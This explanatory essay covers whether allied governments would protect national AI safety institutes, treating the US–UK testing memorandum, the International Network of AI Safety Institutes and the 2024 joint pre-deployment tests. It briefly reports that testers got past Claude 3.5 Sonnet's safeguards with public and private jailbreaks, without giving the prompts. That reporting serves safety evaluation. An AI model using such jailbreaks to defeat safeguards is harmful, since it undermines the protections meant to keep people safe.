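# Allied governments as defenders of national AI safety institutes

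## How a safety institute can be ended, and what an ally can do about it

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, but usually has no power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

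These bodies have formal ties with one another. In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on testing, a written statement of intent that is normally not legally binding. A wider group launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that November. If foreign governments come to rely on an institute's work, a government that wants to close it may have to deal with their objections as well as those of its own legislature and voters. Closing it could damage diplomatic relations. Whether the prospect of such damage has protected any institute, and the American one in particular, depends first on how an institute can be ended and who decides.

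### What the US institute does and what it rests on

The Commerce Department gave the new institute a broad brief: to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments where researchers could evaluate emerging risks. Its most visible work has been pre-deployment testing, or testing models before their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that let the institute examine their major new models before and after release.

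*A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (Brookings, 2025) describes an early evaluation by the institute, published in November 2024, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It covered biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The testers compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. They found improvement in all the areas of capability, and they got past the safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. The companies took part voluntarily, and the institute could publish its findings but could not order anyone to hold a model back.

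In October 2024 a presidential memorandum on national security also made the institute the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing. Congress had passed no law establishing the institute or its duties. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that was lobbying for such a law in late 2024, pointed out that the institute had been created by an administrative change within an agency, so a department-level decision could alter its scope or eliminate it. The group had a reason to make the institute's position sound precarious, but Brookings, in March 2025, likewise described the institute as established "on a temporary basis" within NIST. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chaired the House of Representatives' AI task force, had tried in 2024 to establish and fund it through an appropriations bill. In February 2025 he promised to reintroduce legislation,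 but a month later the institute still had no statute.

A statute would have helped, though perhaps less than its advocates hoped. In January 2025, within days of returning to office, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and told agencies to review, within 180 days, everything they had done under it. A president cannot revoke an act of Congress by executive order, so he could not have abolished a statutory institute that way. The institute could still have been weakened by a small budget, a vacant director's post or new priorities.

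### Four ways to lose an institute

The most obvious way to end a safety institute is to close it. The Secretary of Commerce, who answers to the president, could dissolve the US institute, and Congress could do the same by law. Everyone would notice, and foreign partners would notice first because the office they worked with would no longer exist.

Defunding the institute involves more decision-makers. Congress decides how much money NIST gets and may reserve some of it for a named purpose or forbid spending on one. If Congress hasn't set an amount for the institute, the department and NIST have considerable freedom to decide how much it gets. The amounts are small for a federal department. The Center for AI Policy put the institute's funding for fiscal year 2024 at $10 million, the lowest announced figure in a comparison with Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore. An office that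 small can lose most of its funding without a publicly reported vote.

An institute can also lose its staff. The department can dismiss people or freeze hiring, and a president can order government-wide cuts that affect the institute without being aimed at it. Others may resign, because AI companies want to hire people who can evaluate advanced models. A few resignations can end a line of research even if it remains on the organisation chart.

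Repurposing means keeping an institution open while changing its name, tasks, staff or budget. The Secretary of Commerce can do this by announcement, as with the June 2025 renaming. Whether it amounts to harm depends on the change and on who is judging. Brookings strongly supported the institute but still thought "safety institute" was something of a misnomer, since safety is only one part of what makes a system trustworthy. It preferred the new British label, which emphasizes security, as closer to the real work. Anyone who calls a repurposing a loss therefore has to name the task that was dropped.

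Of the four ways to end a safety institute, repurposing is the hardest for an ally to object to, because the partner office still exists, still answers letters and is still a party to the memorandum. The ally would have to complain about another country's work programme, which governments rarely do in public and which the other side can easily describe as interference.

### What an ally can do

Allied displeasure can deter only if the officials who decide expect it beforehand and care about what they would lose.

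The most direct response is to stop sharing. An allied institute could withhold test results or threat information, stop lending staff, or stay out of joint testing exercises, in which several institutes test the same model partly to compare their methods. This works only with things the ally can keep from one country while giving them to others, such as confidential findings about a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. It doesn't work with published research, which anyone can read. Joint work with an institute stops anyway once the institute has closed, so the threat has force only if another part of the closing government, perhaps an intelligence service, wants what the ally holds. The ally must also be able to withstand the consequences of the break. The leading AI companies are mostly American, so a foreign institute that falls out with Washington may put its own access to their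 models at risk.

Public criticism is easier, but it needs an audience in the country concerned, and it may not reach the right one. Sabrina Arias, a political scientist at Lehigh University, argues that when a leader announces a withdrawal from an international body, the announcement works mainly as a cue to the leader's own supporters. In the United States, such announcements tend to weaken Republicans' support for particular forms of cooperation but leave wider public support for global governance largely intact. If supporters take their cue from the leader, foreign complaints reach mostly people who already disagreed with the decision. Critics also need to have avoided doing the same thing themselves. Britain had renamed its own institute, and moved its emphasis from safety to security, four months before the United States did anything similar, which left it poorly placed to object to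 a change of name.

An ally with more at stake could use issue linkage, which means making cooperation on one matter depend on concessions in another. It might hold up a trade concession or a technology agreement until the institute's future was settled. To do this, the ally must have something the other government wants, be willing to forgo what it would have received in return, and convince the other government of both. Most of America's allies depend on it for security and trade more than it depends on them, so the United States could retaliate and do the ally greater harm. Ministers would risk a tariff deal over an AI testing office only if the office mattered a great deal to their cabinet.

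A government may also keep its institute because closing it would look like breaking its word. Academics have studied this possibility more than the others, and their findings are rather discouraging.

Political scientists use the term lock-in for a commitment to other countries that makes a policy harder for a later government at home to reverse. Andrew Moravcsik's *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), one of the best-known treatments of the idea, examines the negotiations of 1949–50 that produced the European Convention on Human Rights to explain why any government would set up an international court to constrain itself. In Moravcsik's account, a government weighs the "sovereignty cost" of handing decisions to an outside body, which reduces its own freedom to act, against the benefit of limiting what later governments can do. He reasoned that this benefit should be greatest in new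 democracies, which had cause to fear a return of dictatorship, and small in old ones. The records supported this prediction. New democracies pushed for binding enforcement, while established democracies joined dictatorships and transitional governments in opposing it and were content to sign declarations.

In his account, the commitment binds later governments in two ways. First, individuals can bring cases to a court whose judgments governments obey. Second, when a government breaches a conspicuous international commitment, its opponents at home have something definite to rally around.

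An administration that wanted its AI institute to outlast the next election had the motive Moravcsik describes, but no way to enforce a commitment to keep it. No court hears complaints about the closure of a testing office, and no citizen can sue under a memorandum of understanding. Moravcsik limited his theory to enforceable commitments for this reason. He noted that signing an unenforceable declaration seems to have no significant consequences for a government, whatever it does at home, and gave the example of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Iran all signed. He tested his argument on one negotiation in one region, so it may not apply to technology policy. If it does, it predicts more or less what happened with the AI institutes: established democracies agreed to cooperate but bound themselves to very little. Without enforcement,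 only one of the two ways a commitment can bind remains, which is the signal it sends to domestic opponents.

In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Charles Lipson (1991) argues that governments by convention use treaties to make their promises more credible, because signing one stakes the nation's reputation on keeping it. Informal agreements have a more ambiguous status, which governments find useful. A memorandum between two ministries is quick to conclude and easy to let lapse, but it gives a safety institute little protection because a government risks little of its reputation by abandoning it. Even a government that keeps a promise to test models jointly could in principle close its institute and do the testing through another agency.

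The last way for allies to matter requires the least of them. An institute's domestic supporters can point to its counterparts abroad. The Center for AI Policy did this in its appeal to Congress, which listed the better-funded institutes of other countries and warned that the United States would be at a disadvantage if they did superior work. No foreign government had to threaten anything. The argument depends on a domestic group with access to decision-makers, and it had one, since leading AI developers joined the call for a statute. But because the argument is for a strong institute that serves national advantage, a government can satisfy it completely while dropping the research that foreign partners cared about most.

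### What leaving has cost governments in the past

There is no large sample of closed AI institutes to study, so the nearest evidence is on states that leave treaties and international organisations. Leaving one is a more formal act than closing a domestic office and should, if anything, provoke a stronger reaction.

Averell Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, measured that reaction using every multilateral treaty ratification and withdrawal recorded in the United Nations Treaty Series. From 1945 to 2010, states ratified 2,579 treaties a total of 74,255 times, and withdrew alone while the other members stayed only 572 times. Schmidt kept the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, because one exit makes others more likely and including the later ones would have distorted the comparison. Using difference-in-differences, Schmidt compared the change in how often fellow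 members ratified agreements with the departing state, from before the exit to after it, with the same change among countries that had never belonged to the treaty. This is meant to remove the effect of anything that changed the departing state's relations with all countries.

Fellow members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the departing state over the following seven years. Countries outside the treaty showed no significant change. The usual idea of reputation doesn't easily explain this difference, since a withdrawal is public and outsiders could have drawn the same lesson about the state's reliability. Schmidt's explanation is that governments react to their own experience. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the remaining parties said they were disappointed and reaffirmed the deal. Japan, which was not a party, said only that it would be discouraging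 if the agreement became difficult to continue.

An effect of 7.9 per cent is real but modest. A state that could have expected a hundred such ratifications would get about ninety-two. The effect grew with the public attention an exit received, which suggests that loud criticism has some effect even where it doesn't change voters' views. It spread to other policy areas only when the abandoned treaty dealt with security or economics, where partners suffer direct losses. Schmidt excludes informal agreements because it is hard to observe when a state enters or leaves one, so the figure does not apply directly to a memorandum on AI testing. A reasonable guess is that closing an institute would have a smaller effect, limited to the governments that had worked with it, and that this effect would spread to other policy areas only if those governments saw the closure as a security matter.

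Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, summarise a dataset built mainly from news reports, supplemented by archives and secondary sources. It holds 488 exits since 1914, including some suspensions, across 198 countries and 534 organisations. The 387 voluntary withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 come to three or four a year, with no upward trend. They argue that states usually leave as a last attempt to bargain for change, and that the states that do so tend to have drifted away from the other members' preferences or to be losing power relative to them. They also argue that leaving damages a state's reputation as a reliable partner with both governments and markets.

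Three of their findings help in interpreting what happens to an institute. By some calculations, states do not carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to withdraw, so a threat that comes to nothing needs no special explanation. About half of the states that leave an organisation later return, which suggests that the damage is often repairable and that a government may count on this when it leaves. Their recent examples of successful pressure offer little help to an ally hoping to restrain Washington, because in both cases the pressure came from the largest member, which could hurt the others by leaving. In 2018 the United States threatened to quit NATO, and other members sped up their defence spending. The same year it threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union and obtained lower costs.

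Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe the American administration's 2026 plan to leave 66 international bodies. The list included only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs. About half the entries were United Nations bodies, and most of the rest were forums, coalitions, funds and programmes that lacked a secretariat, state members or regular full meetings. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the State Department and other agencies may have fought to stay in organisations where the country has a formal voice. A loose network of testing institutes is more like the bodies on the list than those left off it, so ties through such a network may be less safe than formal membership.

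Allies may also follow suit. Most withdrawals from international organizations set off no others, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say the exit of a powerful state can. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years, including Lithuania and Slovakia. If a leading country stopped testing AI models, some of its partners might conclude that their own institutes were no longer worth the money.

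### Organisations that outlive their work

All of this concerns whether a state stays or leaves. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) examines what becomes of organisations that nobody leaves. It classifies 70 international economic organisations from 1948 to 2013 by whether they met, according to the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, and whether they achieved their shared purpose of promoting trade among their members. To judge the second, Gray used a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. An organisation counted as alive if it met and its members traded at least as much as predicted, and as a "zombie" if it met but they traded less. It counted as dead if the yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive.

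Gray classed about 52 per cent of the organisations as alive, nearly 38 per cent as zombies, which carried on without making headway, and around 10 per cent as dead. She concedes that her test of output is crude, because trade depends on much besides the organisation. When she checked her scores against several other researchers' ratings, they agreed closely.

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts more deaths than Gray. Her *Death of international organizations* finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have ceased to exist. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because hers counts every death among organisations of all kinds over two centuries, while Gray's describes the condition of economic organisations in the years of a shorter period. By both counts, most organisations still exist, and most of those have no ally campaigning for them.

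Gray attributes the difference between living and zombie organisations to their staff. Organisations did better when they could attract good people and when those people had the freedom to act. She measured a secretariat's ability to attract staff by the hardship allowance that the US State Department pays for its host city, reasoning that talented officials avoid unpleasant postings. For freedom to act, she used an existing rating of how much independence each secretariat had in practice. Organisations in unattractive cities were more likely to be zombies, and those with real autonomy were less likely to be. Her example is the Caribbean trade body CARICOM, whose secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, once drew the region's best officials. As conditions in the city declined, the secretariat struggled to fill its senior posts and the organisation drifted, though no member had decided that it should.

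An AI safety institute is a domestic office, but it is vulnerable in the same way as an international organisation. It competes for scarce staff with employers who can offer more, and its parent department decides how much freedom it has. It could keep its name, website and seat at international meetings for years after its testing staff had left.

Gray also describes organisations that change their names in the hope of revival. Central American integration went through three names with little change in membership or mandate, and Central Asian cooperation through five. A new mandate can be more effective than a new name. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade after 1975, turned to security in 1990, and built what many observers regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping arrangements. It had failed at its founding purpose but was plainly useful. In a later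 policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray uses four categories (life, stagnation, change, and decline or death) and judges each organisation's meetings and activities against its own past record. A repurposed AI institute can fairly be judged the same way, by comparing what it does now with what it did before, task by task, regardless of its name.

### An invented example

A calculation shows why the choice between closing and repurposing an institute matters so much. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In this example, a government that dislikes its safety institute expects a political gain of 10 from closing it. It would lose 6 at home through complaints from companies and legislators. There is also a 0.2 chance that allies respond in a way that causes a loss of 10, so the expected loss abroad is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The net gain from closure is 10 − 6 −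 2 = 2. Repurposing yields a gain of only 8, because the institute's enemies would rather see it gone, but the losses are 2 at home and 0.4 abroad, which leaves a net gain of 5.6.

| Choice | Political gain | Cost at home | Expected cost abroad | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the institute alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close it; allies do nothing | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Close it; 0.2 chance of a response costing 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
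| Close it; 0.2 chance of a response costing 30 | 10 | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| Repurpose it | 8 | 2 | 0.4 | 5.6 |

Suppose the allies make their threat three times as severe, so that their response would cost 30. Closure then nets −2, and the government would rather leave the institute alone than close it. But it can still repurpose the institute, which nets 5.6. To make leaving the institute alone the best choice, the allies would have to raise the foreign cost of repurposing from 0.4 to more than 6, which is more than fifteen times as much. They would have to do this in response to a step that most of them would struggle to describe as a breach of anything.

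An institute can survive without allied pressure. In the row where allies do nothing, closure nets 4, which is already worse than repurposing. This government would keep the institute open under a new name even if it had no allies, so it would be a mistake to credit foreign pressure with the institute's survival.

Allied pressure can still decide the outcome under other assumptions. Suppose the gain from repurposing falls to 3 because the government's supporters want the institute visibly abolished, not just renamed. Repurposing then nets 0.6. With an allied response of 10, the government closes the institute, because closure nets 2. With a response of 30, it repurposes the institute instead. The allies have then prevented a closure, but the tests they valued may still be gone.

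The two cases look the same from outside, because in both a disliked institute stays open with a different job. Telling them apart requires evidence of the decision itself, such as a closure plan that officials dropped after a partner government objected, or a minister who gave foreign reliance on the institute as a reason for keeping it. Some of that evidence may never become public, because governments often press each other in private. The lack of a recorded protest and the institute's survival are therefore both weak evidence of whether allies objected.

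## The US–UK testing agreement of April 2024 and the joint tests

Britain worked more closely with the US institute than other allies did, so it would have had good reason to object if Washington had closed the institute. The strength of that reason depends on what the two governments had promised each other and what British testers would have lost.

### The terms of the memorandum

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024. Its full text does not seem to be public. The closest available document is the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a short note published the next day that summarises the memorandum's "key elements". The UK government did publish the text of its later agreement with Anthropic, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*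 (2025).

The summary starts with the institutes' general aim of developing an "interoperable" programme of work, which means roughly that each should be able to use the other's methods and results. To that end they intend to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes. This is the most technically ambitious clause, because two institutes that build a test the same way can check each other's results. But it has no deadline, and nobody could say at what point the institutes would have failed to carry it out.

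The US and UK institutes also intend to perform at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model. This is the agreement's only numerical target, and it is low. Anyone can already use a publicly accessible model, so testing one requires no special permission from the developer and cannot reveal problems before release. The institutes met the target in autumn 2024, when they and Singapore's institute ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1, as NIST reported.

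Another clause covers joint technical research, partly to advance scientific knowledge and partly to "facilitate sociotechnical policy alignment", a vague phrase. The institutes intend only to "explore" staff exchanges, which they could do by discussing exchanges without arranging any. They intend to share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The word "contracts" could let developers limit what the institutes share. A company that lets one institute test an unreleased model can make confidentiality a condition, and then the institute can't tell its partner what it found unless the company agrees.

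The strongest wording in the summary is about other countries, with which the two governments "remain committed" to developing similar collaborations. They also intend to work with other governments on international testing standards. They describe most of their own joint work as something they intend to do or explore, apart from a general statement that they will keep looking for new opportunities.

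The summary includes no duration, exit procedure, budget or penalty. The full text may include some of these terms, since memoranda between government departments often have a notice period, but a notice period would only set out how a government could withdraw. The summary also includes no promise to keep an institute open. A government that closed its institute would leave several stated intentions unfulfilled but would not break any published commitment. In Lipson's terms, a government that signs such an agreement stakes about as little of its reputation as a signed agreement allows.

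Officials described the agreement in stronger terms in public. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, Raimondo promised faster work "across the full spectrum of risks", and the department said the partnership would take effect immediately. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* says the two bodies agreed to "share model access", which does not appear in the published summary. In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* of May 2024, the institute's chair wrote that the memorandum had "soldered together" the two institutes. Donelan was more careful in her written statement to the UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), which repeated the clauses and kept the word "intend".

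Bold language of this kind could in principle make the agreement harder to abandon, but it helps less once the minister who used it leaves office. Within ten months of the signing, Donelan and Raimondo had both left and a different party governed each country, so neither new government would have been embarrassed by its own words if it had withdrawn.

### How Britain got to test American models

A testing institute needs access to unreleased models more than anything else. The evidence from 2023 and 2024 mostly suggests that British testers could reach American models without going through the US institute. Closing the US institute would therefore probably not have shut them out, so Britain had less reason to defend it.

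British access to new AI models began with promises from the companies. In June 2023, before either institute existed, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would offer UK researchers early access to their models, according to the New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* (2023). At the Bletchley Park summit that November, leading developers agreed to collaborate with governments on safety evaluations.

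The companies were slow to share their models for testing. The UK institute tested one frontier model before its release in early 2024, but that spring POLITICO reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models before deployment and that only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. The Center for AI Safety, an American research charity, relayed the report in its newsletter, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited the same reporting as evidence that voluntary agreements were weakening. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told POLITICO that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's principal relationship was with the US institute.

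Such a count is uncertain because companies and testers treat dealings over unreleased models as confidential, but it is consistent with what came next. In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and disclosed that the UK institute had tested it beforehand. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called the disclosure a rare move and understood that the institute had so far received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

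Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the UK institute tested a near-final version of the model and then shared its results with the US institute under the memorandum. The US institute had no access agreement with Anthropic at that point. So in the earliest exchange on record, the UK institute passed on results rather than the model itself.

The US institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI followed on 29 August. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute said it planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements in close collaboration with its British partner. When it announced its o1-preview model two weeks later, OpenAI (2024) said it had recently "formalized agreements" with both institutes and given them early access to a research version. Britain therefore had its own agreement with OpenAI.

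OpenAI's case is even less clear than Anthropic's. There is no public sign that OpenAI gave the UK institute an unreleased model before the US institute signed its agreement, and OpenAI mentioned both agreements when describing its "federal government collaboration", meaning its work with Washington. The American agreement may well have made the British one easier to get. Britain's 2024 terms with OpenAI are not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether British access depended on the US institute taking part.

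With that reservation, Britain got its access directly from the companies, which could withdraw it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A functioning US institute therefore did not guarantee that Britain could test a model.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

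By the autumn of 2024 both institutes could ask for the same unreleased model, and they did so twice. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. OpenAI released the full version of o1, which it had previewed in September, on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings on 18 December. Both developers saw the findings before releasing the models. Both also acknowledged the tests, Anthropic in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI in its *o1 System Card* (2024), though OpenAI left out the results.

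The tests were joint in a limited sense. According to the institutes' technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), each ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. Both followed the same procedure. Staff first tried the model on a small set of practice tasks and read its attempts, looking for faults in the set-up that might hide what it could do. They then corrected the instructions and tools and ran the full set.

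For many tasks, the institutes used the model as an agent. Their software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools, and the model proposed an action. The software carried out the action in a sealed-off virtual computer and returned the result, and this repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. For their main measure on the hacking tasks, the institutes counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. This makes sense for assessing misuse, since an attacker can try again after failing.

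The two institutes differed most in where their tasks came from. The US institute relied largely on public benchmarks. For hacking, it used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public competitions in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The UK institute used 47 challenges in the same format, including 32 that its staff and outside experts had written privately. Private challenges can imitate particular kinds of misuse and are less likely to be in a model's training data.

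British experts also graded each challenge by the level of human skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience. The table gives the main published scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and the two technical reports.

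| Task and institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
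| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The machine-learning row uses a different scale from the others. Zero means the model under test did not improve the machine-learning system it was given, and 100 per cent means it matched the best improvement by humans.

Many of the gaps are too small to mean much. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 public hacking challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. The UK institute's Sonnet test had 14 apprentice-level challenges, so the upgraded Sonnet's lead of 36 to 29 per cent comes to about one challenge. A month later, the same model scored 46 per cent at apprentice level as a comparison model in the o1 test, when the institute counted 13 challenges at that level. Its score rose ten points although the model had not changed, which is a good reason not to compare the November and December columns.

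The o1 results show the value of a second tester. o1 looked like an advance on the American challenges, where it solved every challenge that any comparison model solved and three more, all in cryptography. It did slightly worse than the upgraded Sonnet on the British challenges, though the difference was within the margin of error, according to the institutes' technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). An institute working alone would have had only one of these results and would not have known how much it depended on the choice of challenges.

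The version of o1 that both institutes received often failed to call tools properly or to format its output, so they changed their software to help the model recover. They warned that a better-optimised version might have scored higher.

For its biology tests, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. It asked the upgraded Sonnet 1,166 questions about DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers. The model did much worse than human experts on cloning, protocols and figures, and about as well on tables. On the sequence questions, it did slightly better than the experts when it had software tools for analysing sequences, and much worse without them. Tools also helped o1 on similar questions. The UK institute assessed both models in biology too, but did not publish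 its findings.

The institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards, but not o1's. Both institutes routinely got past the safeguards, as earlier researchers had with other models. The UK institute used both public methods and its own. The version of o1 that the institutes examined did not yet have all the protections OpenAI planned to add.

The institutes called the findings preliminary, noted that they had limited time, and said that nobody should read the results as a judgment on whether either model was safe to release. The scores are now out of date. By the time of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, compared with just over 10 per cent in early 2024.

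### What each institute would have lost

If either institute had closed at the end of 2024, the other would formally have kept its access to models, since both had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The practical effect is harder to judge. Without a US partner, Britain would have been a foreign government requesting access from companies that cared far more about their relations with the US government. Clegg's remark suggests that Meta, at least, would have been less willing to deal with Britain alone. However, Britain had obtained models from Google DeepMind and Anthropic before the US institute had any agreement, and in May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, where it could deal with developers in person.

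The US institute would probably have lost more expertise than the UK institute if joint testing had ended. By May 2024 the UK institute had over 30 technical researchers, including well-known academics. It had built the private hacking challenges and Inspect, the software on which the US institute ran its hacking tests of o1. The US institute relied on public benchmarks, which British staff could have run themselves. But it could also bring in specialists from elsewhere in the US government, whose help the UK institute would have found difficult to replace. For the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed the model's hacking attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

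Computing power would have mattered least. The governments intended to share "infrastructures" for evaluation, but the summary does not provide for sharing computing power. Britain was also funding its own computing power through a £1.5 billion programme for government and academia.

If either institute had closed, the other would have lost credibility with developers, and this loss would have been more nearly equal for the two institutes than any other. Testing was voluntary, and a joint request spared companies two uncoordinated sets of tests. A finding about safeguards was also harder to dismiss when two governments had reached it separately. After a closure, the remaining institute would have had to persuade companies on its own that its tests were worth their time.

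This gave Britain a reason to want the US institute kept open, but not obviously a strong enough one to justify a quarrel. If the institute had closed, British testers would have lost a second opinion, some American specialists and some standing with the companies, but they would have kept their own agreements and most of their methods. Unlike the two governments' 2025 technology deal, the memorandum was also not part of a wider bargain that Britain could delay in protest.

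Britain could have withheld its private hacking challenges and unpublished biology findings, which the American agencies that had helped with the o1 test might have wanted. It could not withhold Inspect, which the UK institute had released as open-source software. For a threat to withhold the challenges and findings to be effective, Britain would have had to keep them from the National Security Agency, with which its own signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has shared far more sensitive material for decades. The director of GCHQ sat on the UK institute's advisory board.

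## The launch of the International Network and the expectation that allies would protect the US institute

The April 2024 memorandum gave the US institute one close partner. By late November the institute chaired a network of ten members, so more governments had a reason to care about its future. Donald Trump had by then won the presidential election on a platform that promised to repeal the executive order behind the institute. The institute's supporters needed an argument that would persuade Congress and the new administration, and most chose one that treated foreign governments mainly as competitors.

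### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network originated at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK Government. The leaders "commend" work to create or expand public bodies for AI safety and state a "shared ambition" to develop a network. They say cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together, and they qualify the more sensitive items with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

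The Seoul Declaration, the leaders' main text from the summit, comes closest to a promise about the institutes themselves. In the version on the UK Government website, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" to "create or expand" safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions", including supervisory bodies. A government that closed a young institute would go against the spirit of this sentence, but it could still comply with its literal wording by pointing to a research programme or a regulator, because the leaders listed these as alternatives.

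On the day of the summit, the UK Government told the press that the agreement had "committed nations" to launch a network together. "Committed" is stronger than "ambition", and British and American officials had talked up their memorandum in a similar way a few weeks earlier.

The Network's membership changed before its first meeting. Germany and Italy had joined in the Seoul statement, but Kenya had not. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed in September that Kenya would be the last of the initial members. Germany and Italy were not members in their own right and had only whatever influence they could exert through the EU.

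Raimondo announced the Network in May, and the two departments scheduled the San Francisco meeting in September, before the election. These dates suggest that the launch was not conceived as lock-in, an attempt by an outgoing administration to constrain its successor, even though it took place two weeks after the administration lost the election. Raimondo may still have had a change of government in mind, as any official planning in 2024 would have.

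The members met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. NIST's fact sheet on the launch lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the Network also attended. The agenda covered the risks of synthetic content (text, images, audio and video made by AI), the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems.

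The US institute took the chair. The members had not yet settled how the Network would govern itself or how often it would meet, and put both questions on the agenda. CSIS had pointed out beforehand that the Seoul statement contains no rules on leadership or voting, so the members could act only by consensus or through projects that each could join or ignore. No member therefore had a procedure for raising the closure of another member's institute. The chair gave Washington a position to lose, but it also made the member whose future was most in doubt the Network's first leader.

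### What the members promised each other

The mission statement is the Network's founding text. In the copy that the Canadian government published, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices". These bodies adopted the statement themselves, so it could promise that they would share their research, but not that their governments would keep them open.

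The wording is as noncommittal as it was in Seoul. The Network "is intended to be a forum", and its members "aim to facilitate" a common technical understanding of risks and "intend to encourage" a common general approach to safety. They chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. No clause requires a member to keep or fund an institute, or to preserve its name or tasks.

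A country also did not need an institute to belong to the network. CSIS noted that Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would create one, and the phrase "government mandated offices" could cover almost any body that a government nominates. The United States could have dissolved its institute, sent officials from another part of the Commerce Department to the next meeting, and remained a member in good standing, and an ally who wanted to protest could not have cited anything in the text.

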